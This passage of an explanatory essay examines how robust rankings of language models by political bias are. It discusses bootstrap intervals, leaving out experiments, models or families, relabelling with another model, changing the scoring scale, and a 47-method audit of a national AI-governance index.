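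Using the same draw for every model preserves this advantage. Longjohn and colleagues calculate that if two models' scores are about equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is about 70% of what it would be if the scores were independent. They therefore recommend looking at the interval for the difference between two models. The models' separate 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

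Suppose the four invented models' scores have a standard error of 0.003 on vocabulary and 0.03 on sentiment, with independent errors, and for simplicity that the standard deviations used for the z-scores are fixed. The difference between two composites then has a standard error of 0.27. P would rank ahead of R in about 52% of samples, ahead of Q in about 82% and ahead of S in practically all of them. A table that reflected this uncertainty would give P, Q and R ranks of 1–3 and S a rank of 4.

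Bootstrapping can miss real differences if one of the experiments is small. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models on three tasks, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B was truly better, but only on the smallest task. The 95% interval for A's average minus B's was −0.059 to 0.010, which includes zero.

A Bayesian model, which combines the data with assumptions about how good each language model is likely to be, then narrowed the interval to between −0.021 and −0.003, correctly putting B ahead. However, those assumptions already put B's accuracy at 52.5% and A's at only 50%. Prior knowledge can help when data are scarce, but someone ranking political bias would rarely have such knowledge and could easily be accused of assuming the result.

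A bootstrap also can't detect errors that affect every sample. Reflection AI used 10,000 samples to compare versions of Beam, and notes that its intervals leave out systematic grading errors and uncertainty in the reference scores. If gpt-4o-mini consistently misreads one company's writing style, resampling that company's texts will repeat the error.

### Leaving out experiments and models

Leaving out each experiment in turn shows whether a rank depends on a single experiment. This requires only the z-scores. If a model has a composite C from four experiments and scores z in one of them, removing that experiment changes the composite by (C − z)/3. For example, a composite of −0.5 would rise to 0 without the vocabulary experiment if the model's vocabulary z-score were −2. The composite would hardly change for a model whose four z-scores are similar.

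The orientation tests would be the most informative experiment to leave out of Rozado's ranking, because he doubts their relevance to ordinary use and they are the only experiment with separate texts. If the order changed a lot without them, readers would have to decide whether they care more about what models write or how they answer test questions.

Leaving out one model at a time shows how much the order depends on the reference population. In the four-model example, P narrowly leads R, but R overtakes P if either S or Q is left out. This is because R ranks above P when the ratio of the vocabulary standard deviation to the sentiment standard deviation is above 0.1, and that ratio rises from 0.098 to 0.131 without S and to 0.121 without Q. P and R both stay ahead of Q whichever other model is left out.

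With real models, it also makes sense to leave out whole families, such as the five Llama models among Rozado's 20, and check whether each pair of remaining models keeps its order. Comparing rank numbers would be misleading, because every model below a missing one moves up a place even if nothing else changes.

### Changing the labeller and the scale

A different labelling model could change the policy and sentiment results, which make up half of the composite. The ranking could change if the new labels differed from the original ones more for some ranked models than for others, as the grades from Anthropic's two graders did for Llama 4.

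The obvious test is to label the same texts again with a model from another company and recalculate the ranking. Each of Rozado's models wrote 5,160 labelled texts, so relabelling all 20 conversational models would take about 103,000 labels. A random sample of 500 texts per model would need a tenth as many and would probably reveal any large disagreement. Having people rate a smaller sample would help show which labeller is closer to human judgement.

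Changing the scale takes even less work. Landsgesell and colleagues did this for ScoringBench, ranking its prediction models once by average z-score and once by average rank. The correlation between the two rankings averaged about 0.97 across the benchmark's measures of prediction quality. It was above 0.95 for most measures but 0.81 for one test of whether predicted probabilities are accurate.

A correlation of 0.97 still allows many small changes in order. If the scores are roughly normal, about 8% of pairs would switch places, or about 15 of the 190 pairs among 20 models. A composite of four experiments may also be more sensitive to the choice of scale than ScoringBench's average over 101 datasets.

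Landsgesell and colleagues also average the five test runs on each dataset before ranking, because those runs are related and would otherwise look like extra evidence. Rozado's three orientation tests are similarly related, which is a good reason to average them first, as he did.

### An example with 47 rankings

The fullest recent example of this kind of testing comes from a ranking of countries. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, combine 38 indicators of how 135 countries govern AI. An independent audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways:

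- 42 rankings combined seven ways of scaling the indicators (including z-scores, min-max and percentile ranks), three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random), and arithmetic or geometric averages of the main components.
- Four used countries' ranks on the indicators, for example by taking the average or median rank.
- One compared countries in pairs and gave each a share of the weight for every component on which it beat the other.

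The published rank intervals use only the 15 rankings with a linear scale and arithmetic averages, and drop the highest and lowest rank for each country. The intervals are narrow at the top and bottom, where Norway is always first and South Sudan always last. They can be very wide in the middle. China ranks 42nd with an interval of 40 to 72, and South Africa 77th with an interval of 48 to 79.

Changing only the linear scale had little effect on the ranking. Changing the weights had a larger effect, especially when equal weights replaced the index's original weights, which give AI policy 60% and civil society 10%. Rank-based methods changed the order more, and geometric averages and pairwise comparisons changed it the most.

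If political rankings behave similarly, the choice of experiments and weights deserves more attention than the choice between z-scores and min-max. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the index has many more indicators than Rozado has experiments and uses a form of min-max itself.

The audit also left out one indicator at a time. Removing the share of low-carbon energy had the greatest effect, but it changed the countries' ranks by only 34 places in total. A ranking based on four experiments instead of 38 indicators would probably change much more when one is left out.

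Adeleke and colleagues use only the linear rankings because, they say, these are easier to interpret and match the index's own method. This is reasonable for explaining the official ranks, but it excludes the methods that changed the ranking most. They also drop each country's two extreme ranks, which narrows the intervals further. A ranking of models by political bias should also include the full range of ranks, particularly if a model's rank changes a lot under a method that someone could reasonably prefer.

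The range over 47 methods shows how much the choice of method matters, while a 95% bootstrap interval describes chance variation in the data. The range has no probability attached because the methods are not a random sample. The two should therefore be reported separately.

### What Rozado tested

Rozado reports one check of this kind. Two other distance measures gave similar results in the vocabulary experiment. This supports one step in one of the four experiments, but it doesn't show that the combined ranking would stay the same.

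He doesn't report rank intervals, or rankings that leave out an experiment, a model or a family. He also doesn't test another labelling model or a scale other than z-scores.

Anyone with his archived answers and labels could run most of these tests without generating new text. Only a change of labeller would require new labels.
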